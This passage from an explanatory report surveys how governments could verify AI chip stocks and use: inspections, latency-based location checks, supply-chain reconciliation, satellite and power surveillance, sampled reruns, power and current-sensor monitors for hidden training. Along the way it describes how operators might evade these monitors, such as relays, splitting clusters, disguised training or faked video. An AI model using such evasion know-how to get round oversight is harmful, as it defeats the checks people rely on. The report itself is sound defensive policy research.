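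Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works, examining the labels for tampering, and checking the company's representatives against names it submitted in advance. If a chip has a built-in secret key, inspectors could also have the chip sign a message, since a key is harder to copy than a label.

Inspectors also need a current list to sample from. US officials often lack one, because export records cover only receipts and, as Avellar and Grunewald note, ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. One class of pre-approved foreign data centres must keep such logs and report twice a year, and the authors suggest extending that duty to others.

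### Why notice periods matter

If inspectors send the 149 serial numbers a week ahead, the operator has to recover or counterfeit only the missing chips on that list. If they announce the visit but reveal the numbers on arrival, it has to do so for all 200 missing chips. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample themselves, on site, from a list that the operator can no longer change.

Advance notice also helps an operator that keeps undeclared chips in a declared building, because the operator can remove them before inspectors arrive. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, criticises the bill on this ground. The House committee's version accepts "periodic" audits as one of several security mechanisms, but Rehman argues that visits must be random or at very short notice. The wording doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the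 Commerce Department could still require them.

International inspections involve more delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under its dispute procedure, a country has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to answer it. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the country that raised the concern can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a site of its choosing. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for an answer. Five days are still enough to empty a room of servers, so the complaining country would want to watch the roads around the site from the moment it complained.

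Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking a customer to send back particular chips at short notice. They rate such requests as highly effective, because a customer that has sold a chip can't easily return it, but nobody yet uses them to check exports.

Between visits, cameras and guards at the exits can show whether chips leave. Video inspections cost less than visits but are easier to stage, and an operator might use AI to fake the footage. Cost matters because BIS has few resources for inspections. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau in 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave it short of what it needs. They propose that accredited private auditors do some of the inspections, but no accreditation system exists.

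### Timing a chip's reply

A verifier can check a chip's location remotely by measuring how long it takes to answer. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply after four milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 400 km of the server if the signal travelled by fibre, and within 600 km whatever the connection. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area. The method can often identify the country or region a chip is in, but it can't distinguish two buildings in the same city.

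A chip's owner would find it difficult to fool the method by manipulating the network. Hainan, a Chinese island province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The owner could install a relay in Singapore, but the relay would have to forward the server's request to Hainan and wait for the signed response. Because the owner can only add delay, the chip can appear farther away than it is but not closer.

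A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a legitimate chip in Malaysia may answer slowly when its traffic takes a long route. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post, points out that network congestion could also cause false alarms, and that the verifier needs trusted servers close to the chips.

The published tests are small. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on H100s that used ordinary Google cloud servers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on a rented cloud chip, in which the timing was consistent with the chip's true site and ruled out nine of 11 false locations around the world. One of the 169 measuring points that replied gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong. The researchers could discard that result because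 it disagreed with the others, but such an error might go undetected in a system with only a few servers.

Nvidia has also built a location check into optional software for its customers. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which cites Reuters, the software measures the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and can indicate which country a chip is in.

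Estimates of how long it would take to introduce location checks differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about who would try to defeat the checks. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, estimates that it could take as little as six months. The institute expects a worldwide system to need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Scher and Thiergart expect secure location checks to take at least two years, because they assume that a government is trying to defeat them. If the government's engineers extracted the key from an H100, they could put it in another device near the server and use the real chip anywhere. It isn't clear how well Nvidia has protected the keys in H100s.

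*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores identifying a chip by its hardware characteristics, which could make a stolen key less useful. GPS would be difficult to use instead because its signals are too weak to reach chips inside data centres and are easy to fake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests satellite services whose signals are harder to fake, but owners would probably have to install antennas.

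The main advantage of remote checks over inspections is that a verifier can query every chip, so detecting small losses no longer takes thousands of visits. But a chip that is broken, switched off or still in a warehouse doesn't respond. If 3% of an operator's 10,000 chips fail each year, 300 stop responding, and ten stolen chips could easily pass as failures. Inspectors could ask to see all the chips that don't respond, which would take about a ninth of the work of finding ten missing chips by random sampling. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this kind of combination, in which remote checks run continuously and inspectors follow up on anomalies.

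### Comparing declarations with production

None of these methods can find a chip that its owner never declared and never connects to the verifier's servers. The best way to start looking for such chips is to subtract the declared and scrapped chips from factory production and ask about the rest, as verifiers can do for chips sold before a registry existed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a secret factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex for anyone to build today, so any hidden chips must have come from known factories. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, so a verifier can compare a chip designer's figures with its suppliers' records. Suppose each chip uses six memory stacks, and the designer declares one million chips but bought 6.3 million stacks. The extra 300,000 stacks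 are enough for another 50,000 chips. They may be spares or defective parts, but the designer should be able to show them.

Public estimates of ownership leave a much larger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That million is an estimate of the chips outsiders can't account for, and most of them may be in ordinary use.

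Even a few per cent of uncertainty can conceal a large cluster. Suppose a country declares one million H100s, and a verifier estimates that one million were delivered, with an error of up to 3% either way. The country could still have up to 30,000 undeclared H100s, enough for the 47-day training run of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example.

The verifier would need to know deliveries to within 1% to rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, and to within 0.08% to rule out a cluster of 758. A 3% error in counting the world's 20.2 million chips is about 600,000 chips.

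A chip maker can avoid most of this uncertainty by giving the verifier its serial numbers. The remaining errors arise after the chips leave the factory. Avellar and Grunewald note that only a few large distributors handle Nvidia's chips, but they sell to many small resellers around the world. An auditor can sample chips and compare their export licences and customs filings with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipts.

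Such comparisons have exposed discrepancies. For example, Malaysian import records contradicted Nvidia's account of its dealings with Megaspeed. But smugglers can forge documents or create companies to receive the goods. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers often import chips legally into a third country, relabel them and send them on to China, after which the importing company disappears. The shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, and expect them to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

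### Looking for undeclared sites

Factory records can show that chips are missing but not where they are. To find them, verifiers look for buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's size estimates with the schedule in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The training times assume about 10^15 FLOP per second from each H100 equivalent. At 40% utilisation, training on H100s would take about two and a half times as long.

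| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When the draft treaty expects to find it | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under three hours | Day 1 | Power use like a small city's |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | About 10 megawatts; large cooling plant |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | A 12-metre container |
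| 16 | Two years | Year 2 | Two servers in a room |

**Satellite images** work best for large sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. As the authors acknowledge, this is weak evidence for an exact limit, because it comes from a single study and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The test also involved sites that nobody was trying to hide.

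Finding a data centre doesn't prove that it contains AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart note that most data centres have no AI chips. Inspectors would have to enter the suspicious ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check a data centre's design information, as nuclear inspectors do for nuclear plants, so that operators can't build hidden rooms for undeclared clusters.

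**Electricity records** can help identify data centres, which draw large amounts of power day and night, but so do other users. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts, and telephone exchanges and cold stores also run around the clock. Scher and colleagues would therefore send inspectors to any site with unusually high consumption, including all aluminium smelters, in case someone had converted one into a data centre.

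As with Malaysia's planned disclosures, power use gives only a rough chip count, even at a site with one type of chip. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100 for a whole site, while Scher and Thiergart use 1.2 to 1.3 kilowatts. A site that draws ten megawatts could therefore have between 7,700 and 10,000 H100s, or more if some are idle.

A mixed site is even harder to check. Suppose an operator declares 5,000 H100s that use six megawatts and ordinary servers that use four, and the meter shows ten. If the ordinary servers use only three megawatts, the extra megawatt could power 830 undeclared H100s, more than the threshold in the November rule. A meter reading is more useful as an upper limit on the number of chips running, because a site with a six-megawatt supply can't run 10,000 H100s at full speed.

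A government could also power a secret data centre from a naval reactor, without using the public grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has around 100 of these reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Buried power lines would be harder to keep secret, since satellites could see the construction work.

**Whistleblowers** can reveal chips that don't show up in satellite images or power records. A large secret data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, and any of them might report it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty offers informants protection and asylum, and they rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 H100s. That rating is optimistic for small sites, since a handful of loyal employees might be enough to run one. It also assumes that governments would sign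 such a treaty only if people were already very worried about AI.

Using several methods together helps less than it would if their chances of success were independent. If satellites, power records and whistleblowers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a site, together they would find it 87.5% of the time. But an operator can lower all three chances at once by splitting its chips among small sites, which are harder to see from above, use less power and employ fewer people.

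### How much could stay hidden

The main studies agree that inspections of declared sites are technically possible now. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report, Scher and Thiergart estimate that countries could introduce them in less than a year. They assume political will similar to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they call a very optimistic assumption. They also have low confidence in most of their estimates.

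Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, think rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today, but expect them to become verifiable with five years of serious effort. This is compatible with MIRI's shorter estimate, because proving what chips have computed is harder than counting them. Verifying computations would also require new equipment in data centres and a facility that both sides trust.

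MIRI's two reports differ in their emphasis on hidden stock. Scher and Thiergart doubt that verification can rely heavily on searches for secret data centres. They argue that a government could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and that searches become more promising above about 50,000. Developers may be able to train one model across many sites, so twenty hidden clusters of 5,000 could together provide 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory.

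The later report, by Scher and colleagues, has a faster schedule. They expect every cluster above 1,000 H100 equivalents to be found by day 10 and every cluster above 100 by day 100. This depends on owners obeying a legal duty to report, sellers opening their records, and governments preparing before the treaty starts. Most chips are in a few large facilities, so the coalition could register most of them quickly even if many small clusters remained unregistered. A government that wanted to hide chips could falsify its part of the work, and Scher and colleagues expect the search for secret state projects to continue after year two.

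Koopmanschap and Barten think that searches can find most undisguised clusters of 10,000 H100 equivalents, but that nobody can fully rule out deliberately hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000. They use the roughly one million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to one million H100s into China.

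These figures are similar in scale but measure different things. The owner of a smuggled chip might declare it in return for payment or an amnesty, which is why Scher and colleagues propose buying up chips. An unaccounted-for chip may be in a university laboratory that nobody has asked to report its stock. Only some of the chips in either category would be available for a secret project. But 100,000 H100s could complete the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP run in about two weeks, so even the low end of the smuggling estimate would matter if one group controlled all the chips.

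The draft treaty would ban clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities, but satellites reliably detect only sites about 600 times that size or larger. The range between those sizes is the largest gap in verification, and there verifiers would depend mainly on sales records, informants and the honesty of the governments that sign.

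## Checking what declared chips were used for

A verifier who has counted every chip in a data centre still doesn't know what the chips computed. Suppose an operator declares that 30,000 H100s spent 47 days answering customers' questions. The same chips could have completed the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP training run from the earlier example in that time. Cloud providers' records are the easiest evidence to start with, because providers already keep them and can do so without reading customers' data.

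### What a cloud provider already knows

Providers bill customers by chip type and time, and monitor power and network traffic to keep their machines working. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and compared the records that providers collect. The next table is based on their findings.

| Record | What it shows | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Bills: type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Customers can hardly alter it |
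| Traffic between machines | Which machines worked on the same job | Customers could change the pattern, probably at some cost in speed |
| Traffic to and from the outside | Whether the job served outside users | As above |
| Power use | Roughly how busy the machines were | As above; power doesn't rise in proportion to computation |
| Activity counters in each machine | How hard the chips and their memory worked | As above; only some providers collect it |
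| Code and data | What the job was | Providers normally can't see it |

Large-scale training tends to look different from inference. During training, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet. An inference service with many users has continuous internet traffic, and its load usually rises and falls with the time of day.

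The amount of work is easier to establish than the type. For the 30,000 H100s, the bill alone gives an upper limit of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and activity counters that showed 40% utilisation would lower it to 4.8 × 10^25. That is still only an upper limit for any one job, since the customer may have run several. The customer may also have done part of a job at another provider, so Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate how fast a customer computes as well as the total.

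Software can classify jobs from such records. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data from a set of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a provider handles 2,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are training runs that the customer must report. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would flag 19 of the 20, along with 99 of the other 1,980, so about five out of six flags would be mistaken. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what each large job is, checking the declaration automatically, and following up when the result is unclear.

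*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical feasibility, likewise reports that providers' existing data covers the main indicators a regulator needs. It adds that classifiers become less accurate when a customer splits training across several providers, and that good results with cooperative customers don't show how a classifier would perform against uncooperative ones.

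### Rerunning a sample of the work

A verifier can test a declaration more directly by repeating some of the declared work. For a training run, the developer saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals, together with the code and data used between them. The verifier picks a few intervals at random. For each one, it starts from the earlier snapshot, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the later snapshot. For inference, the verifier feeds recorded requests to the declared model and compares its answers with the recorded ones.

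Suppose the developer of the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP model divides its run into 10,000 intervals of about seven minutes. If the record of one interval in ten is false, rerunning 30 intervals gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. That would take 1,000 H100s about four days at 40% utilisation. If only one in a hundred is false, a 95% chance requires 299 reruns, which would take the same chips six weeks. Storing 10,000 snapshots of a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, would also take eight petabytes (eight million gigabytes), not counting the other data needed to resume training.

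If a rerun matches the declared result, it shows that the declared code and data produce that result. Whether the code and data comply with the rules needs a separate check. A match also doesn't show that the declared chips did the work, or that they did nothing else, because rerunning the declared work can't reveal hidden work.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier could deal with undeclared work at a known data centre. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. An operator with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If checked work accounts for 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 would be enough for about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but it is the most the draft treaty in the previous section would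 allow for any training run. The verifier also needs to know how long the declared work should have taken, because an operator could overstate the hours.

An honest rerun may not exactly match the original result, because chips round numbers as they calculate, and the same sum done in a different order can give a slightly different answer. The verifier has to accept small differences, and a dishonest operator may try to exploit that tolerance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists two further unsolved problems: detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun, and estimating how efficiently a given job should run on given hardware.

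### How much hidden work a power reading can exclude

If every operation used the same amount of energy, a verifier could calculate the total operations from an electricity meter and subtract the declared ones to find any that were undeclared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how close a verifier could get to this on Nvidia's A100, an older training chip. They assumed that the meter is accurate, that the operator can't tamper with it, and that the declared work took place. A verifier would have to confirm the last assumption separately, for example by rerunning some of the work.

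They start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power the chip draws without doing any declared or hidden work. The meter shows only total power, so a few operations that each use a lot of energy can look the same as many that each use little.

**Why the energy varies.** A chip uses energy mainly when its transistors switch on or off, and several things affect how many switch per operation. The number format matters most. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes much more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and in the experiment the choice of format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Few transistors switch when a chip multiplies zeros, so the values of the numbers also matter, and they changed the energy by a factor of 1.9.

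Fetching data from farther away also takes more energy. The effect was only 4% in this test, because the calculation did a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data, but it could be much larger for work that depends on memory. Finally, chips run at a higher voltage when their clock is faster, and energy rises with the square of the voltage. The researchers couldn't control the clock on their machine, so they took a factor of about 1.5 from other published work.

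Across 60 measured combinations of number format, data values and data location, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to 19.5, about 25 times as much. If the verifier confirms that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range for that work narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The chip's overhead power also varied, from 63 to 96 watts, depending on what the chip had been doing beforehand.

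From these ranges, the researchers calculated the most hidden work that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could have computed in the same time. With a meter and a confirmed number format, the share is 1.16, which is more than the chip's whole capacity. The share can exceed 1 because the researchers measure capacity in the 16-bit format of the declared work, while an A100 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

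The share is highest when the declared work takes up about 42% of capacity. At that level, uncertainty about the energy cost of that work leaves room for hidden operations worth 0.90 of capacity, and uncertainty about the overhead leaves room for another 0.26. The share would be zero if the declared work filled the whole chip, because there would be no time for anything else.

The calculation assumes that everything favours the operator at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. To find out how much extra work an operator could actually hide, the researchers compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with only the declared work and one with extra work added. The extra work reached 0.41 of capacity. The worst case for this kind of meter is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be far too high for enforcing a strict limit.

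More information about the chip or the work reduces the uncertainty, which lowers the bound. Each row of the next table includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work not excluded, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The chip's clock speed and where its data was | Not calculated |
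| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy as two pieces of a real language model that the researchers tested | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead was that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work lets the verifier measure how much energy it uses instead of allowing for the full range. This helps only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the original run. Otherwise, the bound stays at about 1. No method of observing the clock is ready for use, though the researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick it up.

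The 0.059 figure relies on the last two rows, which depend on assumptions about hidden work and the state of the chip. Without those assumptions, a verifier who reran the work and observed the clock would get 0.34. That would fall to 0.23 if the verifier could assume that hidden work used 16-bit numbers, which the researchers think is likely for anyone training a frontier model.

If these shares applied unchanged to 10,000 A100s over 30 days, a verifier couldn't rule out hidden work of up to 9.4 × 10^24 operations at a share of 1.16, 2.7 × 10^24 at 0.34 and 4.8 × 10^23 at 0.059. All three amounts are below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only the last is below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24.

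The researchers don't claim that the shares apply to a group of chips, because an operator could divide declared work among the chips in many ways. They tested one chip at a time and read its energy use from its own counter. An outside meter's readings would also include energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply, which would increase the uncertainty. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but other chip models may behave differently.

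### Recognising declared work by its electrical pattern

The current a chip draws changes from moment to moment as it reads data, calculates and updates a model, so it reveals more about the chip's work than total energy use does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples from one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. Training was especially recognisable when the chip updated the model's weights.

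This approach requires examples of the forbidden work, and the software may fail on a kind of training it has never seen. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes software that was trained only on the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else.

He clamped a current sensor to the supply cable of one H200 and took about 200,000 readings per second. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. Over 23.4 hours, he recorded the chip while it idled, read prompts, generated text, trained the model and did non-AI work. The first three activities were the declared work. Some of the training used one of five strategies for escaping detection.

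The software divides each recording into five-second windows and scores how unusual each one looks compared with declared work. It flags a window if the score exceeds a threshold determined from a separate set of declared recordings. The monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, so that a single odd window doesn't trigger it.

Kimpson then ran the monitor on a full day of recordings not used to train it. These contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among the declared inference, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically three seconds after the training began. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode started, and Kimpson counted these as detections only if the monitor had been mostly quiet between episodes.

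The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. It raised none during the 28 minutes of inference, but that test was so short that the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large data centre, because monitoring 10,000 chips separately would produce about 27,000 a day.

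The monitor's performance depends entirely on the recordings of declared work that it uses as a reference. If inspectors forget to record an activity that the operator has declared, the mistake is usually obvious to the verifier. When Kimpson left out both idling and prompt reading, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which would make it unusable.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. In one test, the monitor had learned only text generation, but the recordings used to set its alarm limit also included idling. The monitor treated idling as very unusual, so the limit rose until almost nothing exceeded it. The lack of false alarms would have made the monitor look excellent, but it missed all 188 episodes. Including training in the reference recordings had a similar effect, because the monitor then treated training as normal.

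Inspectors would therefore have to control the chip while they made the reference recordings, and make sure it did only the declared work. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of a single run flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. They should then test the monitor regularly on known training. The faulty monitor in Kimpson's test flagged only 0.17% of this training, compared with 100% for the working one. This test isn't conclusive, because a monitor can recognise obvious training and still miss training that looks more like the declared work.

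An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. The monitor raised an alarm almost continuously when the chip ran undeclared non-AI calculations, and it flagged training that discarded every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

### Amount and type

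The A100 experiment suggests that power readings are weak evidence, while the H200 experiment detected every hidden episode. These results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Total energy sets only a loose limit on how many operations a chip performed, but the pattern of its current can show that it was doing something other than the declared work. Similarly, a household's monthly electricity bill doesn't reveal how many loads of washing it did, since a hot wash can use several times as much energy as a cold one, but a second-by-second recording of its power use might show when the washing machine was running.

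Kimpson's monitor doesn't measure how much hidden training took place. A ten-minute alarm gives the verifier a period to investigate, but that period could contain many operations or few.

The two experiments also assume different opponents. The bound of 1.16 covers anything an operator might do within the measured ranges, whereas the 188 detections involved training that Kimpson had hidden in a fixed way. He didn't test an operator who adapts to the monitor, or the kind of evasion that most reduced detection in earlier studies, so his result doesn't guarantee that the monitor would catch all hidden training.

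### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson tested a small model on one chip. The hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters is about 2,400 times the size, and it would train on tens of thousands of chips that share power supplies and cooling. A commercial operator also serves many models under changing loads, and inspectors would have to record every kind of declared work. Kimpson didn't test how quickly that task grows, or whether one sensor could monitor several chips.

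Some evidence covers whole facilities, but it comes from simulations. In a large training run, the chips usually perform each step together, so the building's power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When the simulated operator did not try to hide training, the software distinguished at least 96% of training runs from declared inference, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed only two power readings per second, far fewer than the sensor on the H200 took.

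The researchers also simulated eight ways of hiding training, and seven failed. The eighth concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed between 93% and 267% more compute to train an equally good model this way. This is encouraging for verifiers because detection software that doubles the compute needed to cheat is useful even if it sometimes fails.

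However, the comparison was with declared inference, and many large computers do other work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from heavy scientific calculations such as climate simulation. Gargiulo and Kulp separated AI from non-AI work, but on a single chip and with ten million readings per second. Nobody has yet shown that this can be done from the power supply of a real data centre.

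Some rules would be hard to verify even if a sensor could always recognise training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Monitoring could help enforce a ban on all new training, but a rule that banned only some experiments would require inspectors to know what each experiment was for. Scher cites an estimate that researchers used fewer than eight H100 equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic improvements in two leading models, so monitoring would have to cover very small groups of chips. He concludes that checks on chip use still need a lot of research before governments can rely on them.

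### Checking work without revealing it

To rerun part of a training run, a verifier needs the developer's code, data and weights, which are among the developer's most valuable assets to a competitor. If the verifier represents a rival state, the developer's government may refuse to allow access. Sensor readings can also reveal secrets. In their A100 paper, Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's structure from the magnetic field around a chip. A verifier's recordings of a chip's electrical current might therefore need the same protection as the code.

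Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a small cluster guarded by both sides would be enough. The verifier would learn whether the results matched without taking away the code or weights. The report lists building such a cluster as a still unsolved problem, partly because each side would have to trust chips that the other might have altered.

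**Trusted hardware.** Some chips, including the H100, have a protected area that runs agreed software and hides the data inside from everyone else, including the machine's owner. Heim and colleagues hope that customers could use this to prove a single fact about a job, for example that they ran a particular safety test. Researchers have not yet shown that this works reliably in commercial data centres, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

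Aarne and Petrie describe hardware that could confirm that a training run met a set of requirements without revealing the exact figures. A regulator might learn that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but not whether it used 2 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^25. This would protect commercial secrets better than the European filing, in which the provider states its total to two digits. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it would give no information about data centres that don't have the hardware.

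**Fingerprints of network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A device on the cables calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of all the data that passes through. The verifier receives only the hashes, which don't reveal the content. Later, the verifier selects some hashes at random, and the operator sends the corresponding data to a secure facility. Software there checks that the data matches the hashes and reruns the computation behind it, without showing the content to the verifier.

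The sampling works like chip inspections, so if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The operator has to keep all the original data, because it doesn't know which records the verifier will choose. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a chatbot's answers leave the data centre one token at a time, each in about 200 bytes of packaging. The operator in the earlier example produces 10 million tokens per second, so it would then need to store more than 170,000 gigabytes a day.

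With this design, neither side has to trust the other's processors. The hashes travel through an optical cable that splits the light, so the operator can see exactly what the verifier receives. The device is meant to prevent the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre undetected through the monitored cables. It doesn't stop the work itself, and inspectors would still have to make sure that there were no other cables. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, though rerunning AI work exactly remains a problem here too.

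Verifiers could avoid some of the secrecy problem by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections would be fast enough to deliver text to users, but too slow for the large amounts of data that chips exchange when they train one model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and network equipment, but not the code. They would learn only that the groups couldn't efficiently join in a large training run, which may be enough for an agreement on training compute. Each group could still train a small model on its own.

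Several of these methods would give a verifier or its government considerable power over other people's computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends applying them only to large-scale computing (thousands of advanced chips in use for several months). It also recommends requiring several parties' approval before any verification system could also shut chips down. It expects the technical methods to remain open to circumvention until research progresses substantially. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner because they need no new technology.
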